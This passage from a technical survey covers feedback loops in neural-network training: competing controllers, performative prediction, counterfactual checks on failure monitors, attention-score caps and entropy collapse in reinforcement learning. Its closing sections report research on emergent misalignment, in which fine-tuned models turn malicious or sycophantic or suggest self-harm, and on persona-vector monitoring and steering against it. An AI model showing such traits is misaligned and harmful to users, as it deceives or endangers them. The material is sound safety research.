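Another process may also change the quantity that a controller regulates. In the firing-rate controller, the offset has the same effect as the unit's learned bias, a constant that gradient descent adjusts. Suppose gradient descent lowers the bias by 0.001 per batch, moving the unit towards firing on 10% of inputs, while the controller raises the offset by 0.001 per batch to reach 50%. The two changes cancel, so the firing rate stays the same while the bias keeps falling and the offset keeps rising.

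*Load Balancing Neurons* reports this competition and recommends batch normalisation and weight decay to limit it, but some competition remained. On CIFAR-100, the network with a 50% target ended with the largest weights of the eight methods, partly because its biases had grown to oppose the offsets.

Roulet and colleagues found a more damaging conflict, in which the second controller was gradient descent itself. With a constant learning rate η, the sharpness λ usually rises until it is near 2/η and then hovers there. Their explanation uses a simplified model, where *x* is the network's position along the sharpest direction and *a* and *b* are positive constants:

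$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda_t)\,x_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(a - b\,x_t^2)$$

While ηλ is below 2, *x* shrinks and the sharpness rises. Once ηλ passes 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and *x* grows until the term *b x*² is large enough to push the sharpness down again.

Suppose a tuner lowers the learning rate as the sharpness rises, so that ηλ always equals 1.9. Each step then multiplies *x* by −0.9, so *x* shrinks towards 0 and the term that reduced the sharpness disappears. The sharpness therefore keeps rising, and the tuner keeps cutting the learning rate. When Roulet and colleagues trained networks on the full data at every step, two classical tuners cut the learning rate about a thousandfold. The tuners lowered the loss more on individual steps, but they ended with a higher loss than a well-chosen constant learning rate did.

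Roulet and colleagues then designed a rule that aims for the edge of stability instead of staying below it. When each step used the full dataset, the rule generally matched or beat the best constant learning rate. Aiming about 3% above the edge often helped further, but 25% above usually made training diverge. The advantage was smaller with small batches, where the sharpness rises less.

Baveja and colleagues' scheduler also cuts learning rates in response to curvature, so it might run into the same spiral. Their learning rates levelled off, which suggests that this didn't happen within 40 tasks. After the first 30% of training, the scheduler can lower a layer's learning rate but not raise it, and it stops lowering the rate once the effective step falls to 0.12. On a stream with no planned end, "the first 30%" is undefined, so an operator would need a different rule for raising learning rates.

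### A better number without better learning

A controller adjusts the network to keep a diagnostic on target, so a good reading of that diagnostic shows only that the controller works. The reading is no longer independent evidence that the network is healthy.

The clearest example comes from *Load Balancing Neurons*, which removed the learned scale and shift that usually end a normalisation layer. These can move a unit's signal away from the point where it switches on. Without them, a network with layer normalisation and weight decay reached 91.2% on the ImageNet pairs, the best result of all and 1.4 points above the controller. Its firing rates ranged from 0 to 100%. Adding the controller with a 50% target pulled the rates closer together, as intended, but lowered accuracy to 90.7%. The same target slightly improved a network with batch normalisation, so the best firing rates depend on the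 network's design.

Language models show a similar mismatch. Wang, Gao and colleagues tried a proportional step and reduced the busiest expert's excess load from 4.4% to 2.8%, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 9.50 to 9.53. Han and Zhong compared four ways to balance the experts in models with 1 billion parameters, after tuning each one separately. Prediction loss was highest, at 3.69, for the method with the best balance, a penalty on unequal loads, and lowest, at 3.65, for the method with the worst balance. Some balance is still necessary because idle experts waste hardware and learn nothing, but past a certain point more balance did not improve the predictions.

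## Checking a prediction after acting on it

If a repair succeeds, the predicted failure doesn't happen, so the log contains a warning and no failure, just as it would after a false alarm. The packing shed's staff kept an unrepaired copy of their network so that they could distinguish the two cases.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure from falling. When the hospital later compares the forecasts with the outcomes, the model seems to overestimate the risk. Because better treatment makes the model look less accurate, doctors may abandon a model that was helping their patients.

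### Forty flagged checkpoints

Suppose a monitor flags 40 checkpoints as likely to fail within the next five tasks. Without repair, 30 of them would fail. Engineers repair all 40, which prevents 24 of those failures and causes no new ones.

| | Fail | Do not fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without repair | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| With repair | 6 | 34 | 15% |

Engineers who repair every flagged checkpoint see only the bottom row, so the monitor seems to be right 15% of the time. They would see the same row if the monitor were bad and the repair useless, with only 6 of the 40 checkpoints ever in danger. To tell the two cases apart, they can save a copy of each checkpoint before the repair and train it on the same data. Of these unrepaired copies, 75% fail, so the monitor is right 75% of the time and the repair lowers the failure rate by 60 percentage points.

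Copies also reveal damage that the totals hide. If the repair had rescued 26 checkpoints and broken 2 healthy ones, 6 would still have failed. Comparing each repaired checkpoint with its own copy separates the rescues from the breakages. Let *b* be the share that would succeed without repair, ρ the share of failures that the repair rescues, and β the share of successes that it breaks. The repair does more good than harm when

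$$\rho\,(1-b) > \beta\, b, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\rho}{\beta} > \frac{b}{1-b}$$

With 26 rescues and 2 breakages, the ratio on the left is 4.3 and the one on the right is 0.33, so the repair is clearly worthwhile. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) applies this test to a robot, using paired runs with and without a correction. On one task, the first 324 pairs gave a ratio of 1.31 when 1.72 was needed, which counted against the correction. All 972 pairs gave a ratio of 1.61 when 1.55 was needed, which is roughly break-even. When rescues and breakages nearly balance, even a few hundred pairs can lead to the wrong conclusion.

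Even an accurate alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) compares robot monitors by the cost of acting on their alarms. In the two main tests with a strong robot policy, it could not show that any real monitor lowered costs compared with never intervening. Changing the response to an alarm from an immediate stop and reset to a scripted recovery cut the excess cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4.

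### Predictions that change their own outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the problem a general form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In ordinary machine learning, a model with parameters θ faces a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as $\mathcal D(\theta)$ and define the performative risk as the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

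$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\;\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. It is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced would return the same model:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim \mathcal D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\;\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A stable prediction may not be the one engineers want, as the flagged checkpoints show. Suppose the engineers repair more thoroughly when the monitor predicts a higher risk *p*, so that the failure rate becomes 0.75 − 0.6*p*. The monitor first predicts 75%, and 30% of the checkpoints fail. Retrained on that result, it predicts 30%, the engineers repair less thoroughly, and 57% fail. After further rounds, the prediction and the failure rate both settle at about 47%. The monitor now looks perfectly calibrated, but 47% is neither the risk without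 repair nor the risk after full repair. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality cannot be refuted by the data it induces, so checking more outcomes of the same kind would not expose the problem.

Accuracy is also a poor goal here. If the monitor always predicted a 100% chance of failure, the engineers would make the full repair and only 15% of the checkpoints would fail. But its average squared error would be 0.85, compared with 0.25 at the stable point, so choosing the monitor with the lower error would triple the failures.

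Repeated retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and sufficiently bowl-shaped, and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. A sharp threshold violates the last condition. If engineers make repairs only when the predicted risk exceeds 50%, a prediction of 75% leads to full repairs and a 15% failure rate. The retrained monitor then predicts 15%, so nobody repairs anything and 75% fail. The next monitor predicts 75% again, and the cycle repeats.

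Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that such oscillations can also occur when the response is gradual but strong. They compare the danger to a vaccination campaign that makes influenza so rare that vaccines seem unnecessary when the risk is reassessed.

The theory of performative prediction fits continual learning only loosely. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data, which isn't guaranteed for a monitor that watches a changing network.

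The opposite error is harder to notice, because the prediction helps cause the failure and then looks right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours are predicted to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better. Without it they die even sooner, and the model then separates long survivors from short ones more clearly than before. Similarly, operators who stop training every checkpoint that a monitor predicts will fail never see whether any would have recovered.

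Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with two groups of patients, that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding treatment, because it has changed nothing. A drop in accuracy after deployment may therefore be a good or bad sign, and only a comparison with untreated cases can show which.

### Why engineers can copy a network but not a patient

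Engineers can restart the system from a saved checkpoint as often as they like, with and without the repair. Even with identical data and random seeds, tiny rounding differences in the hardware may make the runs diverge, so borderline cases need several runs with the repair and several without it.

Only the checkpoints that the monitor flags need copies. The others receive no repair, so their outcomes already show what happens without one. But engineers still have to test them, because otherwise they will never find the failures the monitor missed. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes an old problem with diagnostic tests, called verification bias, in which doctors use the test result to decide whether a patient gets the biopsy that would confirm it.

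Engineers who repair a live service can keep an unrepaired copy of its weights for comparison, whereas a doctor has no untreated copy of a patient. But the engineers cannot copy the users, who react to whichever version they see. If the repaired version talks to the users while the unrepaired copy trains on the same log, the copy learns from corrections to answers it never gave. After a while, it no longer shows what the service would have become without the repair.

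### Withholding the repair at random

When copying is impossible, the best substitute is to leave a random share of the flagged cases unrepaired. If engineers withhold the repair from 10 of the 40 cases and the true failure rate is 75%, the standard error of their estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{10}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points. The estimate could easily come out at 60% or 90%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 75 untreated cases. Ten are still enough to show that a repair this strong works, because the estimated reduction of 60 points has a standard error of about 15. They also have a price, which is about 6 failures that the repair would have prevented.

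The cases left untreated have to be chosen at random. Cases that went untreated for other reasons are a poor substitute because, as *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) points out, untreated patients disproportionately have a low predicted risk. If engineers skip the 10 checkpoints that worry them least and 4 of those fail, the monitor will seem to be right 40% of the time instead of 75%.

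Random selection doesn't have to give every case the same chance, though. Suppose 20 of the alarms are mild, 10 of them correct, and 20 are severe, all correct. Engineers could withhold the repair from half of the mild cases and only a tenth of the severe ones. They would then expect 5 failures among 10 mild cases and 2 among 2 severe ones, a misleading 58% overall. Feng and colleagues correct for this by dividing each case by its probability of selection. Each mild case counts as 2 and each severe case as 10, which gives 30 failures in 40, or 75%. But two severe cases now carry half the weight, so the estimate is less certain.

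Randomisation can slow the discovery of a fault as well as speed it up. Feng and colleagues simulated a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors who offer follow-up appointments to those at high risk. Randomising the appointments helped to detect errors in the predictions for patients who had an appointment, since these patients were rarer. It slowed the detection of errors for everyone else, because it left fewer patients without an appointment.

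Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculated how many patients to hold out in order to retrain a risk score. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women in the holdout set still receive ordinary care, but their doctors do not see the score. A larger set leaves more women without the score's benefit, while a smaller one makes the next score less accurate. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave optimal sizes of 10,271 and 13,313, or about 3% of the total. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same for both, at about 8,170, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. The team had no access to the original patient data and used simulated data designed to resemble it.

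### Delays and old logs

A milder option is to delay the repair. A lottery decides which flagged cases get the repair at once and which wait for, say, 1,000 training steps. Every case eventually gets the repair, and the failures during the wait show what happens without it. But slow failures may not occur before the wait ends. If only half of the 30 failures would occur within 1,000 steps, the rate estimated from the delayed cases will be about 38%, which is a lower limit on the true rate. Waiting may also make the repair harder.

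Engineers can also replay logged data from before anyone acted on the warnings. They run the monitor over old checkpoints, note which ones it would have flagged, and look up what happened to them. This causes no new failures, but the results come from an earlier system and are little help in estimating the effect of a repair that nobody had yet tried.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses such records as an untreated control group to calculate a range of possible results for a new alert system. The calculation assumes that correct alerts do no harm and wrong ones do no good. The range was 0.140 wide with a cautious threshold that produced few alerts, but widened to 0.454 with a lower threshold that produced many more, because the old records contain less information about a system that intervenes more often.

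Comparing failure rates before and after the repairs began is riskier. If failures were already falling by 5 points each season, another fall of 5 points is no evidence the repairs helped. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends extending the earlier trend and comparing the new results with it. In its illustration, outcomes after a system's introduction fell short of the extended trend, which suggests the system did harm.

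Statistical corrections to logs recorded after the repairs began need stronger assumptions. Every kind of case must have had some chance of going unrepaired, and the log must contain everything that influenced both the decision to repair and the outcome. If engineers repaired every flagged checkpoint, the log has no unrepaired flagged checkpoints to give extra weight to. Feng and colleagues note that an accurate monitor makes this more likely, because people follow it more closely. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that the data in its own medical example supported neither assumption.

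### When withholding is unacceptable

Letting a copy fail on a test machine harms nobody and uses only computation. Whether engineers can justify withholding a repair from a system that people rely on depends on how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. They could tolerate a film recommender learning slowly for a week, but not leaving a system that checks drug doses unrepaired when they already have good reason to think it will fail.

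Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding no one out can be less ethical, because the whole population then gets worse scores. They prove that, under certain assumptions, total harm eventually grows more slowly with a holdout set than with the usual alternatives. They accept that this doesn't apply where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable. Their argument also concerns total harm, although the harm of going without a score falls on the people selected by the lottery. The argument is most persuasive where ordinary care is already good and the condition is not life-threatening.

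The case for withholding repairs also weakens once copies or early trials have shown that a repair prevents most failures, because each further withheld case then mainly makes the estimate of the monitor's accuracy more precise. Engineers can then limit withholding to mild alarms, or run an untreated copy in the background without showing its answers to users. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospital units to use a model or not, but warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

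### A test on changes nobody had made

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) relied on being able to restore a network after each experiment. He built small networks of 24 components with known roles, hid the roles, and had each system switch off its own components and record how much the output changed. A predictor trained on these records then had to forecast the effect of changes not yet made.

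Pairs of components were the difficult part. If *C* is the change in output, the interaction between components *i* and *j* is

$$J_{ij} = C(\{i,j\}) - C(\{i\}) - C(\{j\})$$

Two components that back each other up have a large positive value, because losing either one does little and losing both does a lot. Tomaszewski gave every predictor the results for all 24 single components and varied the number of pairs whose results it also received. The average error on held-out pairs fell from 0.0335 with 4 pairs to 0.0148 with 56. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88, over 30 new networks.

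This is a strong test because Tomaszewski froze the predictors before carrying out any held-out change, so the results did not exist when the forecasts were made. As a control, he trained another predictor on the same results but shuffled which pair each result belonged to. Its error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the correctly matched version.

Tomaszewski also tested whether the forecasts improved decisions. In each of nine rounds, the system had to switch off one of six pairs of components while doing as little damage as possible. After it had committed to a choice, he carried out all six options, which no hospital could do. On a scale from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst, choices based on the forecasts scored 0.26 and random choices 0.38. But a simple rule that added up the effects of switching off each component alone scored 0.29, which was not significantly worse than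 the forecasts. The learned predictor did far better than the rule when components backed each other up (0.01 against 0.33) and far worse on ordinary pairs (0.21 against 0.01). Neither did well with components that worked only in combination.

"Experimenting on themselves" somewhat overstates what happened, since a separate statistical model made the predictions and the networks did not go on learning. The study shows that a system's records of past changes can help forecast new ones, but it did not test forecasts of failures that develop over thousands of training steps. In a larger test on photographs, a related method predicted fairly well which repairs would protect a network from damage. However, it did no better than trying out a few repairs directly, and accuracy differed by 0.03 percentage points.

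### A short protocol

1. When the monitor raises an alarm, save the complete internal state before anyone acts on it.
2. Write down two testable forecasts, one for the system with the repair and one for the system without it.
3. If copying is possible, repair one copy, leave another alone, and train both on the same data in the same order.
4. If it isn't, rule out the cases where a failure would be unacceptable. Use a lottery to withhold or delay the repair in some of the rest, and record each case's probability of selection.
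5. Fix the number of cases in advance, along with a rule for stopping early if the untreated ones do badly.
6. On the forecast date, run the same test on the repaired, untreated and unflagged systems.
7. Use the untreated failure rate to judge the monitor, and the difference between treated and untreated cases to judge the repair. With paired copies, count rescues and breakages separately.
8. Retrain the monitor on untreated outcomes only, or it will learn that the failures it helped to prevent were never a danger.

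## Loops used in training and adapting models

Large projects can rarely follow that protocol in full, because an untreated copy of a training run may cost as much as the run itself. Engineers still use parts of the loop in pretraining, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and adaptation during use. Only adaptation during use is continual learning in the strict sense, in which a system keeps training on a changing stream of data while in service.

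### Foreseeing instability in large runs

The attention layers of a transformer compute a score for every pair of tokens. Each token has a query *q* and a key *k*, which are lists of *d* numbers, and the score is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The layer turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and determine how much each token draws on the others. Scores of 1 and 0 give shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 100 and 0 give almost 100% to one token. Teams training very large transformers had found that training fails when the scores grow too large, but few researchers could afford to reproduce the problem at full size.

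Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the instability in small models by raising the learning rate. They recorded the largest score after 2,000 training steps in models of increasing size, and fitted a curve for each learning rate. Every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged. They used the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 to predict that the next model, with 4.8 billion parameters, would exceed 10,000. When they trained that model, it diverged, and its largest score was close to the predicted value.

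This forecast specified a failure and a threshold, and the result could have contradicted it, but it was tested on only one model. The threshold came from runs with different model sizes and learning rates, so Wortsman and colleagues also tested it directly by forcing the attention scores in a 10-million-parameter network to chosen sizes. The loss got worse when the scores were around 1,000. At 10,000, it was worse than that of a model with no attention, which predicts each token from the previous one alone. A known remedy, normalising the queries and keys before multiplying them, let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3.

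They then looked for unreported problems. Gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, reaching about 10⁻⁸ in the largest case. Adam adds a constant of that size to the denominator of its update, so a gradient equal to the constant produces only half the intended update, and smaller gradients produce even less. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. This second study contains all three steps of the loop, because they measured a trend, predicted a fault from it, and confirmed the fault by changing one setting in both directions.

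A more recent case is a cap on attention scores. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a language model with about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The team used the Muon optimiser, which helps a model learn more from each token than Adam does but makes runaway scores more common. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores soon passed 1,000. The team couldn't normalise the keys because the model's attention design never builds them in full when the model is in use.

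The team's rule, QK-Clip, works on each attention head separately. (A layer has many heads, each with its own queries and keys.) After every optimiser step, it takes the head's largest score in the current batch, $S_{\max}$, and compares it with a cap τ of 100. In its simplest form, it then rescales the weight matrices that produce the queries and keys:

$$\gamma = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\right), \qquad W_q \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_q, \qquad W_k \leftarrow \sqrt{\gamma}\,W_k$$

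If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and both matrices shrink by half, so the score would fall to 100. Unlike the rescaling that turned network A into network B, this changes the head's behaviour because both matrices shrink, so the team left heads below the cap unchanged.

During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads hit the cap at least once. After that, every head stayed below 100 without capping. The loss curve had no spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens. In a smaller experiment, two models with 3 billion parameters, one with a cap of 30 and one with no cap, had almost identical loss curves, so capping seems to do little harm.

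It's harder to say how much the cap helped, because nobody trained a full-size copy without it. In *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a driving model, training with QK-Clip at a cap of 1,000 avoided the loss spikes that occurred without it. But a cap on attention scores can prevent only the instability that those scores cause. *Musec* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that training small language models with the Kimi Team's optimiser still oscillated, and that it failed to converge for two model sizes at the largest learning rate.

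Like the firing-rate controller for small networks, QK-Clip measures and intervenes but does not predict. Neither QK-Clip nor the work of Wortsman and colleagues involves continual learning, since each training run ends before anyone uses the model. QK-Clip might still suit a model that keeps learning from new data, because the rule stays in place when idle and would act again if the attention scores rose.

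### Reinforcement learning and the loss of variety

When developers use reinforcement learning to teach a language model mathematics or coding, the model writes several answers to each problem and a checker marks them. Training then makes the better answers more likely. If every answer to a problem gets the same mark, there is nothing to choose between, so the model needs some variety in its answers to keep learning. A common measure of variety is the entropy of the model's choice of next token:

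$$\mathcal{H} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\ln \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})]$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to token $y_t$ given the preceding tokens. The entropy is 0 if the model always puts all its probability on one token, and 0.69 if it always splits it evenly between two.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. When they did nothing to protect the entropy, it fell towards zero and the scores levelled off. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. One formula fitted all their runs:

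$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

*R* is the score on a validation test, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model and set of training data. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.7, the score is 16% at an entropy of 1, 37% at 0.5 and 50% at 0. The last figure, *b* − *a*, is a ceiling that further training of the same kind can't raise. Three different training algorithms produced the same curve for one model, and both constants changed smoothly with model size, so small models may help predict the ceiling of a larger one.

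Cui and colleagues tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it to the first 36 training steps of models from the Qwen2.5 family and predicting their scores over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. For the final score, it was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

These errors are small, but the forecast was easier than it sounds. On average, three quarters of the improvement had happened by 8% of the way through training, and the forecast began at 15%, so a guess that the scores would soon level off might also have come close. The formula also takes entropy as an input. An engineer can estimate the ceiling early by assuming that entropy will fall to zero, but can't tell from the formula alone when that will happen.

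Cui and colleagues then worked out why the entropy falls. For one idealised training rule, in which the model can adjust every choice independently, the change in a single step is

$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

Here η is the step size and *A* is the advantage, which measures how much better than average a choice turned out. If the choices that score well are mostly ones the model already favours, the covariance is positive and the entropy falls. A rare choice that scores well pushes the entropy up. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and rose and fell with the rate of entropy loss.

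A very small share of tokens caused most of the damage. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Two repairs therefore target high-covariance tokens. Clip-Cov ignores the gradients of a random selection of tokens with a covariance between 1 and 5, amounting to 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov penalises changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance.

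The table compares them with ordinary training and with clip-higher, an earlier remedy that loosens the limit on how fast a token's probability can rise. Each figure is an average over seven mathematics tests. The paper's printed averages differ slightly from the plain means of its seven scores, so the table gives both.

| Method | 7B model, printed | 7B model, plain mean | 32B model, printed | 32B model, plain mean |
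|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

Both fixes improved results by either calculation, with larger gains for the larger model. KL-Cov raised the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, from 16.2 to 30.8.

Simply rewarding entropy worked less well. Reward weights of 0.001 or less had little effect, and a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but the model did no better than the alternatives. As with firing rates, keeping entropy at a healthy level was not enough to improve learning.

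Some of the fall in entropy may come from the training algorithm. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the standard limits on probability changes affect entropy by themselves, with limits on increases lowering entropy and limits on decreases raising it. The loss of variety may also harm more than scores, since *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the more severely a model's entropy collapsed, the worse its confidence matched its accuracy. Cui and colleagues warn that their formula may not be universal, since teams using other models, or answers written by a different model, have seen other patterns.

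This work contains every step of the loop. The researchers measured entropy, forecast scores, made a repair based on a suspected cause and compared the result with a run without the repair. But they didn't forecast how much the repair would raise the score, so the comparison tests only whether the repair worked. The training is partly continual. The model writes the answers it trains on, so its training data change as it does, but the set of problems is fixed and training ends before release.

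### Changes of character during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday question. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme introduced persona vectors to detect and limit such changes. Each vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, flattery (sycophancy) or making things up (hallucination).

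Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, set out the calculation. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under instructions to be evil and once under instructions to be helpful. A second model discards answers that don't fit the instructions. The vector at layer *l* is the difference between the average activations:

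$$\mathbf{e}^l = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^l_{\text{evil}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^l_{\text{helpful}}$$

To monitor a model, engineers measure how far its activations on new answers lie along this direction. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they can extract a trait's vector automatically from only a plain-language description of the trait.

A vector extracted from one version of a model may not work on a later one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early checkpoints of the model Apertus-8B and used them to steer the finished version. The vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked, but those for evil had almost no effect if they came from before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that when the standard extraction method failed for a trait,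 a vector from a related fine-tuned model could still bring it out. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that the trait can't be elicited.

Monitoring can work well under test conditions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven such directions during the fine-tuning of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Over 468 checkpoints from held-out datasets, its monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. Total movement in the activations was a poor warning sign because harmless fine-tuning also moved them a long way, but the pattern across the seven directions separated harmless runs from dangerous ones. Monitoring takes less work than a behaviour test and can substitute for one at the current checkpoint, but it does not yet forecast how the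 model will behave later in training.

The simplest response to a warning is to stop training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes saving and testing checkpoints throughout a 40-step fine-tuning run on insecure code. On average, the models had done 93% of their learning on the task before emergent misalignment appeared, so an engineer could keep a checkpoint from before that point and lose little of what the model had learned.

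### Adding a trait to keep it out

Persona vectors also offer two direct repairs. Engineers can subtract the vector while the finished model is answering, or they can add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^l = \mathbf{h}^l + \alpha\,\mathbf{e}^l$$

Preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model's activations during training. Suppose the training data would raise a trait from 0 to 3. If engineers add a vector that raises it to 3, the activations already fit the data, and training puts little pressure on the weights to change in that direction. When the engineers remove the vector, the trait returns to about 0.

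In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) predicted that teaching a language model new facts might make it more likely to hallucinate in general, because its earlier training supports neither new facts nor invented ones. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways, and then compared both repairs at the strength needed to return hallucination to its original level.

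| Model | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 93% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered while answering | 37% |

Preventative steering was clearly the better of the two, and it did not lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Chen and Arditi describe its side effects as minor, but an operator might disagree, because the model scored 14 percentage points lower on the facts the training was meant to teach.

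Kaczér and colleagues independently tested the method on four datasets of subtly bad answers. The table shows how often a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the subject it was trained on. They ran each setting once.

| Training data | General questions, ordinary | General questions, steered | Trained subject, ordinary | Trained subject, steered |
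|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut general misalignment by an average of 96.6%. The last two columns show whether the model still learned what the data taught. On three of the four datasets, steering blocked much of that learning. This doesn't matter when the data teaches bad legal advice, but it does matter to anyone who wants a model to learn an unusual behaviour.

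Steering did no damage on harmless fine-tuning tasks, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. But it did interfere with reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. A plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers, so steering makes the answers it learns from worse.

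Kaczér and colleagues preferred a different remedy, which resembles replay. They mixed 5% ordinary safe examples into the training data, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted much less well than the aligned model did. This cut general misalignment by 94.3% and still let the models learn the narrow task, though they gave incoherent answers more often than with steering.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) later looked for side effects that MMLU would not detect. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, they applied the method to three models and tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. Yet the trait that steering was supposed to suppress stayed at 70%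 or more in all three models. MMLU scores and the coherence of the answers barely changed.

That change was welcome, and it may have partly restored refusals that fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, one measure of harmful compliance fell from 67% to 61% while another rose from 42% to 59%, so an engineer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded either that the model had become safer or that it had become less safe. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them, which may explain why Tang and colleagues found the traits harder to suppress.

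Engineers can also correct a model's traits after training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in the model's activations that separates its usual helpful character from other roles. If an activation's position along this direction is below a set floor, the method raises it to the floor. Otherwise, the activation is left unchanged. The researchers set the floor using measurements from 912,000 sample answers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages, so an operator would need to recalibrate the floor for each language.

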